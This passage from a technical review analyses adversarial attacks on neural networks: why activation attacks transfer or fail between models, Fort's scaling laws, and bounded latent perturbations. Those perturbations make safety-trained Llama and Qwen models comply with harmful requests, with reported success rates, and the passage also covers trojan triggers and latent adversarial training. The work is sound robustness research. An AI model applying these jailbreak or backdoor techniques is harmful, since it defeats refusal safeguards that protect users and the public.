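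Under the paper's formula, the size of the effect falls as 1/√H, so making a layer four times as wide only halves it. The paper describes this decline as exponential in dimension, but only the chance of transferring any given fraction falls exponentially.

The same model can explain why adding source networks did not help. Seven randomly rotated networks have seven best directions, all nearly perpendicular. A perturbation split evenly among them keeps 1/√7, or 38 per cent, of the full effect on each network. An eighth network's best direction is nearly perpendicular to all seven, so the perturbation hardly affects it. In a wide layer, the search can therefore combine separate attacks on many networks without finding anything the networks share.

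Reordering a layer's neurons does not change what a network computes, and nothing makes two networks trained from different seeds put the same feature in the same neuron. Real classifiers can therefore differ by a random reordering, but not by a random rotation, which would generally change what the network computes because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. The result for a random reordering is almost the same as for a rotation: if the entries of w average zero, R has mean 0 and variance 1/(H − 1). If they do not average zero, the mean of R is positive, because reordering does not affect the part of w that is the same for every neuron.

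A convolutional layer has even less freedom. It can reorder its feature maps, but the positions within each map still correspond to positions in the image. Suppose a layer has 64 maps and the second network applies the same random rotation to the 64 values at every position. The standard deviation of R is then between 1/64 and 1/8, depending on how the readout varies across positions. Rotating all 65,536 activations freely would give a standard deviation of only 1/256. This may partly explain why perturbations at layer 1 sometimes transferred. Gupta and colleagues suggest a different reason, that networks have diverged less by that depth.

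They acknowledge that trained networks may differ by more than a rotation. These networks also compute similar but not identical functions, so the model's perfect transfer for input attacks is an idealisation too.

### When activation attacks do transfer

If mismatched coordinates prevent activation attacks from transferring, the attacks should transfer between networks whose coordinates match. Gupta and colleagues tested this first on language models. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved checkpoints during training, which gave 13 closely related models. They then optimised 80 vectors, placed before the prompt and with no norm bound, to make one model answer harmful requests, and used the same vectors on the others. The attack consistently transferred, often at full strength, but it mostly failed between independently developed models.

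Two measures of similarity help to show what has to match. The average cosine between two models' activations for the same text was above 0.9 for the fine-tuned copies and below 0.05 for independent models. The other measure, CKA, compares the relations between activations for different texts, and rotating one model's activations leaves it unchanged. Some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99 on CKA. A similar internal structure therefore does not seem to be enough if the coordinates differ, just as the rotation argument predicts. (The paper's formula for CKA leaves out the usual step of subtracting the mean, which could inflate some of these scores.)

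The experiments on vision-language models are harder to interpret. In the models that Gupta et al. studied, a small network called a projector converts the image encoder's vectors into a form the language model can use. Schaeffer et al. and Rando et al. had found in 2024 that image jailbreaks, which are pictures optimised to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, did not transfer between vision-language models. Gupta et al. argue that images behave like activation attacks in these systems because each projector converts the encoder's vectors in its own way. When they skipped the encoder and projector and directly optimised the vectors that enter the language model, the attack transferred.

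They attribute this to aligned representations, but their measurements do not quite fit this explanation. For 100 test images, no two models had similar vectors just after the projector, where the successful attack acts. The representations became similar only in the last layer, and only among models built on the same language model.

The derivation suggests how to reconcile the two results. The effect of an activation attack depends on how the later layers respond to the added vector, not directly on where ordinary images lie. Two systems with very different projectors can still contain language models that respond alike. Gupta and colleagues make a similar point when they attribute the failure of image attacks to the projector.

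A later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, reports that activation attacks also fail to transfer between ImageNet classifiers. It also reports that aligning the representations restores transfer, both for image jailbreaks and for activation attacks on language models. This is better evidence than a correlation between similarity and transfer, because it comes from changing the alignment and observing the result.

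Not every image attack should be treated as an activation attack. Yuan and colleagues' altered images often transferred to commercial vision-language models, but each image only had to make the model describe a different picture. Gupta and colleagues note that the successful image attacks they know of differ from theirs, for example by pursuing one target per image rather than seeking a single image that unlocks any harmful request.

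### Input attacks also depend on hidden geometry

Stevinson and colleagues use a network's internal representations to predict when input attacks transfer. They start from superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. The features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, so the features interfere, and raising one changes the readings of others.

In their synthetic task, each input holds evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. A network computes a hidden layer h = Wx, with fewer dimensions than there are classes, and gives class c the score w_c · h. To move an input from class a to class b, the attacker raises b's score relative to a's. The difference between the scores is (w_b − w_a) · h, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the best change to the input under an ℓ2 budget points along Wᵀ(w_b − w_a). The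 attacker therefore changes each input number in proportion to the dot product of its hidden direction (its column of W) with w_b − w_a. This also changes the evidence for classes other than a and b if their hidden directions are not orthogonal to w_b − w_a.

PGD finds almost exactly this perturbation. The two perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two hidden dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, while random directions averaged zero. So the best input attack follows from the arrangement of the hidden layer, even though the attacker computes it without access to activations at test time.

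The arrangement depends partly on the training data. Features that are often active together cause the most interference, so training tends to place them where they interfere with each other least. If all features are independent, many arrangements work equally well, and different seeds lead to different arrangements. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on three kinds of data and tested attacks on 45 pairs of networks for each kind.

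| Evidence for different classes | Similarity of geometry | Transfer of input attacks, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5 |
| Linked in pairs | 0.47 | 33 |
| Linked in a cycle | 0.92 | 98 |

(Similarity is the correlation between two networks' tables of cosines between class directions, here for six classes in two dimensions.)

Transfer rose steeply as the geometries became more similar, but it varied considerably between pairs, with a standard deviation of 18 points in the middle row. These rates come only from the synthetic task. In vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, Stevinson and colleagues found that different seeds usually led to similar geometries, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10.

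### Two kinds of alignment

In both accounts, rotating a hidden layer does not affect input attacks. Stevinson and colleagues prove that networks whose hidden directions differ only by a rotation have the same best input perturbation. The accounts differ on what has to match before an attack transfers. An input attack requires the angles between features to be similar in the two networks, and an activation attack also requires the networks to use the same coordinates.

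Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this difference with two small networks, A and B, each with three inputs, three classes and two hidden dimensions. Both networks use the direction (1, 0) for class 1 and (0, 1) for class 2, but class 3 has the direction (1, 1)/√2 in A and (1, −1)/√2 in B. To move an input from class 1 to class 2, the best attack changes the three inputs in the proportions −1, 1 and 0 on A, but −1, 1 and −1.41 on B, because class 3 interferes in B.

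Suppose we compute both attacks on B with an ℓ2 budget of ε and apply them to A. The input attack raises the margin by 2ε on B and by ε on A, a transfer ratio of 50 per cent. The best activation attack depends only on the directions of classes 1 and 2, which the networks share, so it transfers completely. If we rotate A's hidden layer and readout by 90 degrees, the input attack transfers better than the activation attack.

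| Attack computed on B | Transfer ratio to A | Transfer ratio to A after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Input attack | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Activation attack | 100 per cent | 0 per cent |

An activation attack can therefore transfer better than an input attack, but only if the victim network uses suitable coordinates. Training two networks separately does little to make this likely.

The 5 per cent transfer rate is consistent with the proof that input attacks transfer perfectly, because the proof requires two networks that compute the same function on every possible input. The networks in the synthetic task all had over 95 per cent accuracy, but they could still respond differently to the unusual inputs that attacks create.

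In this task, hidden geometry and function are almost the same thing, because each class's evidence enters the hidden layer along nearly the same direction that the network uses to read the class out. With one input per class, the scores are approximately VᵀVx, where the columns of V are the class directions. The entries of VᵀV are the inner products between those directions, so two networks with the same inner products compute the same function. The rise from 5 to 98 per cent is therefore consistent with both the account that the geometries converge and the account that the functions do. Separating the two would require deeper networks, where quite different features can produce the same function.

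### Does superposition cause the vulnerability?

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary. The evidence for this is strong in the synthetic task. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because every perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer.

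The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. The researchers narrowed the last hidden layer of vision transformers and trained them on CIFAR-10. With two dimensions for ten classes, the angles between class directions predicted well how an attack would change the scores of uninvolved classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Interference in this layer therefore influences what an attack looks like, but it had little influence on how often attacks succeeded:

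| Dimensions of last hidden layer | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, corrupted images | Accuracy, PGD at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6 | 50.2 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 74.8 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 89.1 | 77.2 | 13.8 |

(All figures are percentages. The corruptions include blur, noise and weather effects.)

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that adversarial vulnerability is not just a result of low capacity, since accuracy on corrupted images falls sharply in the narrow networks and accuracy under attack does not. The figures are also evidence against interference in the last layer as the main cause. Widening that layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12 but raised accuracy under attack by only about two points. The narrow network also kept a slightly larger share of its original accuracy under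 attack, about 20 per cent compared with 15. Superposition in earlier layers could still matter, since this experiment did not change those layers.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied earlier layers using sparse autoencoders. These are networks trained to describe activations as a combination of a few features. In the last stage of a ResNet18, an ordinary image activated about 126 features and a PGD image about 351. In the first stage, the count rose only from 33 to 42. This fits the idea that an attack disturbs many interfering features and that the disturbance grows with depth. They also found that adversarially trained networks were easier to describe with a few features, which they take as a sign of less superposition.

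That measure is indirect, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports that adversarial training can instead increase the effective number of features while making the network more robust. Whether the number rises or falls depends on the complexity of the task and the capacity of the network. The rule that less superposition means more robustness is therefore unlikely to hold for image classifiers in general.

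### Random noise at different depths

Researchers also perturb activations at random to study what a network has learned. *APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) adds Gaussian noise to the hidden activations, runs the same image through the network up to 1,000 times, and counts the resulting labels. In one example, with a noise standard deviation of 0.2, a classifier still labeled a typical horse "horse" but had begun to label an unusual one "bird" or "airplane".

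They regard input noise as a restricted kind of activation noise, because changing an image can produce only some of the possible activations. This restriction affected the results in several of their tests. For example, weaker activation noise was enough to change the predictions of networks trained with more random labels, but input noise showed no consistent trend.

To compare depths, Ren and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time in ten ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They measured the entropy of the predicted labels, which is 0 if the network always predicts the same label and highest if it predicts all labels equally often. Noise in early layers left the predictions concentrated on a few labels, while noise in deep layers spread them out. They conclude that deeper layers are more sensitive.

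Low entropy doesn't imply a low error rate, because a network that gives the same wrong answer every time has an entropy of 0. Similarly, when Ren and colleagues added heavy noise to the input, the network tended to give one dominant class whatever the image. A low score for an early layer may therefore mean that the noise barely affected the answers, or that it overwhelmed the image. Ren and colleagues also prove that sufficiently heavy activation noise makes the answers independent of the input. The same could happen under a large universal perturbation, which is another reason to want error rates as well as hits on class B from the ResNet18 experiment.

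An attacker chooses the direction that does the most damage, so even a true error rate under noise would not measure vulnerability to attack. Suppose a perturbation η to a layer's activations changes the output by a · η, for some fixed vector a. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in every activation changes the output by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the ℓ2 length of a. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of σ can change the output by as much as σ times the sum of the absolute values of a's entries.

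If a has only one nonzero entry, the two amounts are equal. If a has the same ℓ2 length spread evenly over 65,536 entries, the noise has the same effect as before, but the attack is 256 times as strong. The two layers would look equally sensitive in a noise test. The same gap appeared in the vision transformers with narrowed layers, where widening the last hidden layer helped far more against corruptions than against attack.

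## Activations against tokens in language models

The budgets so far have limited the size of a change. A budget can instead limit how many numbers the attacker controls and leave their values unrestricted. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025) uses this kind of budget to compare two attacks on language models, one that replaces the tokens of a prompt and one that changes the activations those tokens produce. Fort first posted the study in December 2023 as *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*. The models are now small and old, but the study puts an input attack and an activation attack on a common scale, which the ResNet18 experiment did not.

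### From tokens to vectors

A language model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of d numbers, in a table. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer takes as input and adds to. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and predicts the highest-scoring one. To write a longer text, the model appends that token and predicts again.

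Fort adds his perturbation to the residual stream right after the embedding lookup, before the first layer. The attacker bypasses the vocabulary, but every layer still processes the perturbed activations, so they are "hidden" only in a limited sense. Fort also tried attacks deeper in the network but gives detailed results only for those before the first layer.

Token replacement is a special case of an activation attack with no size limit. Swapping a token with embedding e for one with embedding e′ adds e′ − e to the residual stream, and the activation attacker can add the same vector. With perfect search, the activation attack is therefore at least as strong as token replacement at the same positions, but how much stronger remains to be measured.

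### The scaling law

The attacker tries to make the model continue a prompt with a chosen string of *t* tokens. A vocabulary of *V* tokens allows *V*ᵗ such strings, so choosing one takes *t*·log₂*V* bits. An attacker who controls the activation vectors at *a* positions, with *d* numbers per vector and *p* bits per number, controls *a*·*d*·*p* bits. If the model always picks its highest-scoring token, each setting of those bits leads to a single continuation, so the attacker can reach every target only if *a*·*d*·*p* is at least *t*·log₂*V*.

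That bound follows from counting alone. Fort adds a hypothesis: the attacker needs a fixed number χ of input bits for each output bit. He also lets the attacker control only a fraction f of the numbers at each position, and can require one perturbation to steer n different prompts to n different targets. Setting the bits needed equal to the bits available gives

χ · n · t · log₂V = f · a · d · p.

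Solving for t gives the scaling law:

t_max = κ·f·a/n, where κ = d·p/(χ·log₂V).

- t_max is the longest target the attacker can force, by a criterion given below.
- a is the number of token positions under attack.
- f is the fraction of the d numbers at each position that the attacker may change.
- n is the number of prompts that the same perturbation must steer at once.
- κ, the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens controlled per attacked position.
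- χ, the attack resistance, is the number of input bits needed per output bit.

Under this law, an attacker who controls half the numbers at two positions can do as much as one who controls all the numbers at one position. If χ is also the same for all models, κ should grow in proportion to d.

### Results on eight models

For each setting, Fort drew a random prompt and a random target, then ran 300 steps of Adam, a standard gradient optimiser, to make the target tokens more likely. He did not limit the size of the perturbation, so he did not project after each step. He scored each run by the share of target tokens that the model predicted correctly, and defined t_max as the target length at which this share falls to one half.

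On Pythia-70M, attacks on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 positions gave a t_max of 25, 53, 103, 187 and 346, respectively. If t_max grew in strict proportion from the first value, it would reach 394 at 16 positions, so the growth is slightly less than linear. On Pythia-1.4B, twelve combinations of a, f and n fell near a single line.

Other models fit less well. On Phi-1, t_max rose more than sixfold, from 32 to 205, when the attack went from one position to four. On Pythia-2.8B, steering eight prompts from one position gave a t_max of 23, which implies a κ of 183, but attacking eight positions for one prompt implies a κ of only 104.

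| Model | Parameters | d | κ | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
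| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |

Fort describes χ as "remarkably stable" between about 16 and 25. That is a fair summary of the five Pythia models, where κ varies by a factor of five and χ by less than a factor of two, but the other three models have χ above this range. Phi-1, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B have the same d, yet their values of κ differ by a factor of three, so d alone does not determine κ.

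The absolute values of χ also depend on the scoring. At t_max the model gets only half the target tokens right, but the formula counts all of them. Counting only the correct ones would double every χ in the table.

An attack can work at a distance from the tokens it targets. On Pythia-70M, placing 100 random tokens between the attacked position and the target made no visible difference, and with 2,000 tokens between them, one attacked position still controlled about eight output tokens.

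### Token replacement on the same model

Fort ran the token attack only on Pythia-70M, with random prompts of 40 tokens and targets of one, two and four tokens. The search goes through the attacked positions once, in order. At each position, it tries every token in the vocabulary and keeps the one that makes the target most likely.

To succeed half the time, the token attack had to replace 11.7 tokens for a one-token target, 16.7 for two and 33.4 for four. Dividing target length by attack length gives 0.085, 0.120 and 0.120 output tokens per attacked token. Fort averages these to 0.12, so the attacker must replace about eight tokens to control one. When the attacker changes activations instead, one position controls 24.2 output tokens.

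| Pythia-70M | Token replacement | Activation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bits controlled per position | 15.6 | 8,192 |
| Output tokens controlled per position | 0.12 | 24.2 |
| Input bits per output bit (χ) | 8.3 | 21.7 |

The activation attack is about 200 times stronger per position than the token attack, with measured multipliers of 24.2 and 0.12. If both attacks had the same χ, the ratio of their multipliers would equal the ratio of the bits they control, d·p/log₂V. With V = 50,000, d = 512 and p = 16, this is 8,192/15.6, so the theory predicts that the activation attack should be about 525 times stronger, which is 2.6 times the measured ratio.

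According to the list of contributions in the 2023 version, the two methods nevertheless agree within a factor of 2, but the results table gives a factor of 2.6. The published version keeps only the 2.6. Rounding does not explain the discrepancy, because the rounded ratios, 0.002 and 0.005, still differ by a factor of 2.5.

The averaging might explain it. Fort weights the three token estimates by their squared errors, which gives the least precise estimate the most influence. The usual weight is one over the squared error. With the published errors, this gives 0.093 output tokens per attacked token and a mismatch of 2.0; with errors recalculated without rounding, it gives 0.104 and 2.3. No average is very satisfactory, since the estimates of 0.085 and 0.120 differ by far more than their stated errors.

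Whichever figure is right, tokens exert more control per bit than activations. Fort finds this natural because the model learned to respond to tokens and was never trained on arbitrary vectors.

He also suggests that the model does not use all 16 bits of each number. If it used about six, the two resistances would be equal. This may be true, but if p can be adjusted after the fact, the theory can accommodate a large mismatch. The same problem affects χ. Running a model with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers would double d·p, and so roughly double the calculated χ, while hardly changing the model's behaviour. Measuring the budget in bits avoids the rescaling problem that affects ε, but makes the budget depend on the number format.

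### The missing limit on size

Perturbations with the same number of bits can differ in size. In one of Fort's examples, altering 25 of the 1,024 numbers in the first token's embedding makes a model complete "1 + 2 =" with "turtle". The largest single change is 8.2, and the whole perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 18. Fort does not report the usual size of an embedding, so it is hard to judge how large this perturbation is. Only the optimiser limits its size. At Fort's settings, Adam typically moves each number by at most about 0.1 per step, so 300 steps could move it by about 30.

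Without a size limit on the perturbation, the original embedding doesn't matter, because adding the perturbation can produce any vector. In the main experiments the attacker controls every position in the prompt, so the attack is equivalent to writing a soft prompt, a set of freely chosen vectors used in place of words. (Gupta and colleagues found that such vectors mostly fail on independently developed models.) The experiments therefore measure how much an attacker can do with complete control of a few positions, but not with small changes to them, and the 2023 version leaves attacks with a norm limit to future work.

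This also weakens Fort's theoretical conclusion, which takes the linear law as support for the view that adversarial examples exist because networks have many more input dimensions than output dimensions. Under almost any theory, an attacker who controls more numbers should be able to satisfy more conditions, even if every successful change has to be enormous. The law therefore doesn't explain why small changes are enough, which is what makes adversarial images puzzling.

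Fort argues that the attack is practical in systems that insert encoded documents or images directly among the activations. But an attacker who supplies the document or image can insert only vectors the encoder can produce, and so controls fewer than d·p bits per position.

### How good was the token search?

The greedy search probably understates the strength of the token attack. With two positions, it tries about 100,000 of the 2.5 billion possible pairs, so it can miss a good pair whose first token performs poorly by itself. A better search would lower the token attack's χ and widen the gap of 2.6. χ cannot fall below 1, because *a* tokens can select among at most Vᵃ continuations. At χ = 1, token attacks would be about 22 times as efficient per bit as Fort's activation attack.

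*What's the Magic Word?* (2023) offers a rough check on Fort's result, using stronger search methods, including one that uses gradients to choose which tokens to try. With up to ten added tokens, its attacks made Falcon-7B predict a target token in 46 per cent of cases, with targets spread evenly from the model's most likely next token to its least likely. Fort needed 11.7 tokens to succeed half the time. The similarity is mildly reassuring, but the models and prompts differ, and both results only bound what the best token attack could do.

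For longer targets, *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) suggests that the attack may have to grow faster than the target.

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, looked for the shortest prompt that makes Pythia models produce a given string. For 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, they never found a prompt shorter than the string. This result was almost guaranteed, because there are only enough shorter prompts to produce at most about one in 50,000 of the possible strings of the same length. It is therefore not evidence of how well the search worked.

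They also tested famous quotations, and for almost half of them found a prompt shorter than the quotation that made Pythia-1.4B output it. A few tokens can make a model output a long string that it has memorised, so Fort's resistances apply only to random targets.

### Later measurements of a single vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) studied text compression with an experiment nearly the same as Fort's activation attack. They placed one free vector before a text and optimised it until the model could reproduce the text. Their random texts consisted of dictionary words, which are somewhat easier to reproduce than random tokens.

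| Tokens from one vector | Fort, half correct | Kuratov and colleagues, over 99 per cent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 41 | 65 |
| Pythia-410M | 65 | 72 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 124 | 139 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 124 | 141 |

Kuratov and colleagues got longer texts under a much stricter criterion, probably in part because they allowed up to 5,000 optimisation steps, while Fort used 300. In both studies, the largest model does no better than Pythia-1.4B, although its vectors have 25 per cent more numbers.

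They also confirmed that control grows almost linearly with the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from sixteen vectors, or 448 per vector, compared with 512 from a single vector.

The evidence for a constant χ was weaker. OPT-1.3B, Pythia-1.4B, OLMo-1B and Mamba-1.4B all have 2,048 numbers per vector and vocabularies of about 50,300 tokens, but one vector yielded 116, 139, 249 and 288 tokens of random text, respectively. Kuratov and colleagues attribute such differences to the quality of training, including data, computing budget and architecture. Llama-3.1-8B, with vectors twice as long, reached 792 tokens.

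Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) showed in *Progressive Cramming* how much these figures depend on the method used to find the vector. They optimised a vector for the first token of a text, then for the first two, and so on, starting each time from the previous solution. With this method, Pythia-1.4B reproduced 430 tokens of book text without errors, compared with 160 for Kuratov and colleagues. Parameterising the vector differently raised the figure to 500.

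Ordinary prose is partly predictable, so a fairer measure is how many bits of the model's uncertainty the vector removes. On book text, Kuratov and colleagues removed 793 bits, and Tarasov and colleagues removed 1,639 and then 1,874. The vector holds 32,768 bits in each case, so the input bits per output bit fell from 41 to 20 and then to 17. Because the model was the same throughout, a measured attack resistance is only an upper bound on what the best attack needs, just as a classifier's measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy.

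Tarasov and colleagues also found a problem with scoring by the share of correct tokens. Like Fort's algorithm, earlier work gave the model the correct preceding tokens before each prediction. On Pythia-1.4B, vectors trained for 512 tokens scored 99.7 per cent this way, but only 44 per cent when the model continued from its own output, because one early mistake throws off all the tokens after it. At Fort's t_max, where half the predictions are wrong, the model would rarely write the target by itself.

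Two further experiments are evidence against a law based only on how many numbers the attacker controls. In one, Tarasov and colleagues kept only the first layers of Qwen3-8B and briefly retrained the shortened model. One vector controlled 119 tokens with one layer, 304 with four layers and 774 in the full model, although the vector's length was the same in all three. The layers that process the vector evidently matter as much as its size.

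The other experiment limited the attacker to 256 adjustable numbers that set the vector's position in a fixed subspace learned from other texts. That is one eighth of the 2,048 numbers in a SmolLM2-1.7B vector, so proportional scaling would reduce the standard capacity of 335 tokens to about 42, but the attacker controlled only about nine. Fort's test of f used randomly chosen coordinates, and its results fit the law well, so the choice of directions can matter as much as their number.

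Later work on the dimension hypothesis has mainly used images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) reports that adversarial images become easier to make as resolution rises. On one set of food photographs, the average squared change per pixel needed to cause a wrong label fell by a factor of 5.6 between the 64-pixel and 400-pixel versions. If 64 and 400 are the side lengths of the images, the larger version has 39 times as many pixels, so the total ℓ2 change needed still grew by a factor of about 2.6.

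Instead of comparing input and output dimensions, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate the dimension of the set of all images that a classifier assigns to a class with more than 90 per cent confidence. For an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, this is about 3,060 out of 3,072, while natural photographs of one class span only 10 to 20 dimensions. A set with nearly as many dimensions as the whole space should pass close to every image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy at 8/255.

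Unlike Fort's language experiments, this evidence involves bounded attacks, but it is only a correlation. The theoretical support comes from a simplified model in which each set is an ellipsoid. Even when the ellipsoid has full dimension, its average squared distance from a random image is about 50, an ℓ2 distance of 7.1. A budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most 1.74, so the model does not explain why such small changes are enough.

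## Bounded activation attacks on safety-trained language models

Fort's activation attacks on language models had no size limit. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) fixed the size of the perturbation and measured how often disturbing a model's hidden activations made it comply with harmful requests it had been trained to refuse.

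Gu and colleagues tested twelve open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. Three of the models were base models, which have no refusal training. The researchers perturbed one layer at a time while the model wrote its response, covering every layer of every model in 43,200 trials. Another language model, QwQ-32B, judged whether each response was safe.

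The perturbation usually pointed in a random direction. Four models were also tested with a direction computed from a gradient. Both perturbations have the same size at the same layer, so the random one is a noise control for the gradient-based one.

| Requests with a harmful response, per cent | Random, most vulnerable layer | Gradient, most vulnerable layer | Random, any layer | Gradient, any layer |
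|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 55 | 73 | 96 | 100 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 45 | 74 | 89 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 69 | 64 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41 | 82 | 96 | 99 |

(The Instruct versions have refusal training.)

The two Instruct models almost never complied without a perturbation. At the most vulnerable layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random perturbations succeeded 41 per cent of the time, and gradient-based ones succeeded 82 per cent of the time. On the base version of the same model, gradient-based perturbations succeeded slightly less often than random ones.

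The doubling depends partly on the random seed. Gu and colleagues repeated the random test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three seeds, and the rates at the most vulnerable layer were 42, 56 and 65 per cent. The main results use the seed that gave 42 per cent. With the seed that gave 65 per cent, the gradient's lead falls from 41 percentage points to 17.

### One attempt for every layer

The any-layer rate counts a request as a success if perturbing at least one layer produces a harmful response. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so the attacker gets 32 attempts at each request. If every layer had a success rate of 10 per cent and the attempts were independent, 97 per cent of requests would succeed at least once. But the same requests tend to succeed at many layers, so the average success rate per layer must be higher than 10 per cent for the any-layer rate to reach 96 per cent.

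The any-layer rate also tends to be higher for models with more layers. If an attack had an independent 5 per cent chance of succeeding at each layer, the rate would be 76 per cent for a model with 28 layers and 98 per cent for one with 80. The rate is a fair measure of what an attacker could achieve by trying every layer and keeping the best result, but it is not the chance that a single perturbation works.

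The judge's mistakes accumulate across layers in the same way. QwQ-32B agreed with human labels on 79 per cent of 100 test responses, the best result among the three judges Gu and colleagues tried. If it wrongly labelled 5 per cent of safe responses harmful, independently at each layer, a 32-layer model that never complied would have an any-layer rate of 81 per cent. The paper does not separate false alarms from missed harmful responses, so the actual bias is unknown.

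This problem affects the rate at the most vulnerable layer much less. That rate is still somewhat too high, because it is the largest of 32 estimates, each with a chance error of about 5 points.

### A perturbation as long as the activation

Gu and colleagues attribute the harmful responses to "minor latent shifts". They do not choose a radius. Instead, they rescale each perturbation δ to have the same mean and standard deviation as the activation h that it disturbs:

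δ′ = μ(h) + σ(h) · (δ − μ(δ))/σ(δ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the d numbers in a vector. They then add δ′ to h.

This rule fixes the length of δ′. For any vector with d entries, the average squared entry equals the squared mean plus the variance, so

‖δ′‖² = d(μ(h)² + σ(h)²) = ‖h‖².

The perturbation has the same norm as the activation, a relative budget of 100 per cent. The usual 8/255 budget for a small photograph allows a change with only about 6 per cent of the image's norm. The language-model budget also applies separately to each token the model generates, and success rates rose as responses got longer.

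A random perturbation of this size is nearly perpendicular to the original activation h if the mean of h is small compared with its spread. The perturbed activation is then about 1.41 times as long as h and points 45 degrees away from it. Llama and Qwen models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each block, so the block's input contains the original activation at 71 per cent strength plus an equal amount of noise.

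The same rescaling makes a relative budget a natural choice for language models. Multiplying h and the perturbation by the same constant leaves the next block's input unchanged, so the block's response depends on the size of the perturbation relative to h. A fixed radius lacks this property, for the reasons given earlier for image classifiers.

As in the earlier network with two hidden units, one large coordinate can largely determine a relative budget. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates has the value 64 and all the others have size 1. The large coordinate accounts for about half of the vector's squared length. A random perturbation as long as the vector is spread roughly evenly across the coordinates, so it changes a typical small coordinate by about 1.4, more than that coordinate's original size. Language model activations often have a few coordinates much larger than the rest.

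These perturbations are arguably small because the models usually kept writing readable text. Gu and colleagues compared the perplexity of responses, a measure of how unexpected the text is. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses averaged 702 with rescaled perturbations and 623,489 with raw Gaussian noise, which has a length of about 64 at every layer, however short the activation is. But its responses averaged 886 with no perturbation, compared with 4 for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, so a few extreme responses probably dominate the Llama averages.

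All the success rates come from this one perturbation size. In a linear model with 4,096 activations, the best direction has about 80 times the average effect of noise, so if something similar holds here, a much smaller gradient perturbation might work as well as full-size noise. Gu and colleagues varied the size in one test, on 20 requests to a 3-billion-parameter base model, and found that the loss changed more sharply along the gradient than along a random direction. They did not measure how the rate of harmful responses changes with size, so we can't tell whether small perturbations are enough.

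### Training against activation attacks

Latent adversarial training, or LAT, trains a model on bounded perturbations of its own hidden activations. In the version that Casper and colleagues used, the objective is

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [the maximum of L(g(f(x) + η), y) over all η with ‖η‖ ≤ ε],

where θ stands for the parameters of both f and g. PGD searches for the harmful η while the parameters stay fixed. An ordinary training step then changes the parameters to produce the right answer despite η, and the two steps alternate.

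LAT takes less computation than training against text attacks, which is the reason *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives for using it. Attacking a language model through text requires a search over discrete tokens, while an attack on activations can use gradient steps. Casper and colleagues had a more ambitious aim, which was to find failures that remain unknown until after release because developers cannot search every input. Hidden layers represent concepts more abstractly, so they hoped that a perturbation there could set off a failure without anyone finding the input that triggers it.

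They tested this with trojans, secret triggers that are planted through the training data and make a model misbehave. They planted trojans in a ResNet-50 image classifier, trained it further on clean images, and tested it with the triggers and with 18 kinds of attack not used in that further training. They compared methods by the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness. LAT's improvement in this trade-off was 68 per cent larger than that of input-space adversarial training, both for the unseen attacks and for trojans triggered by a patch. For trojans triggered by natural features of an image, it was only 1.5 per cent larger.

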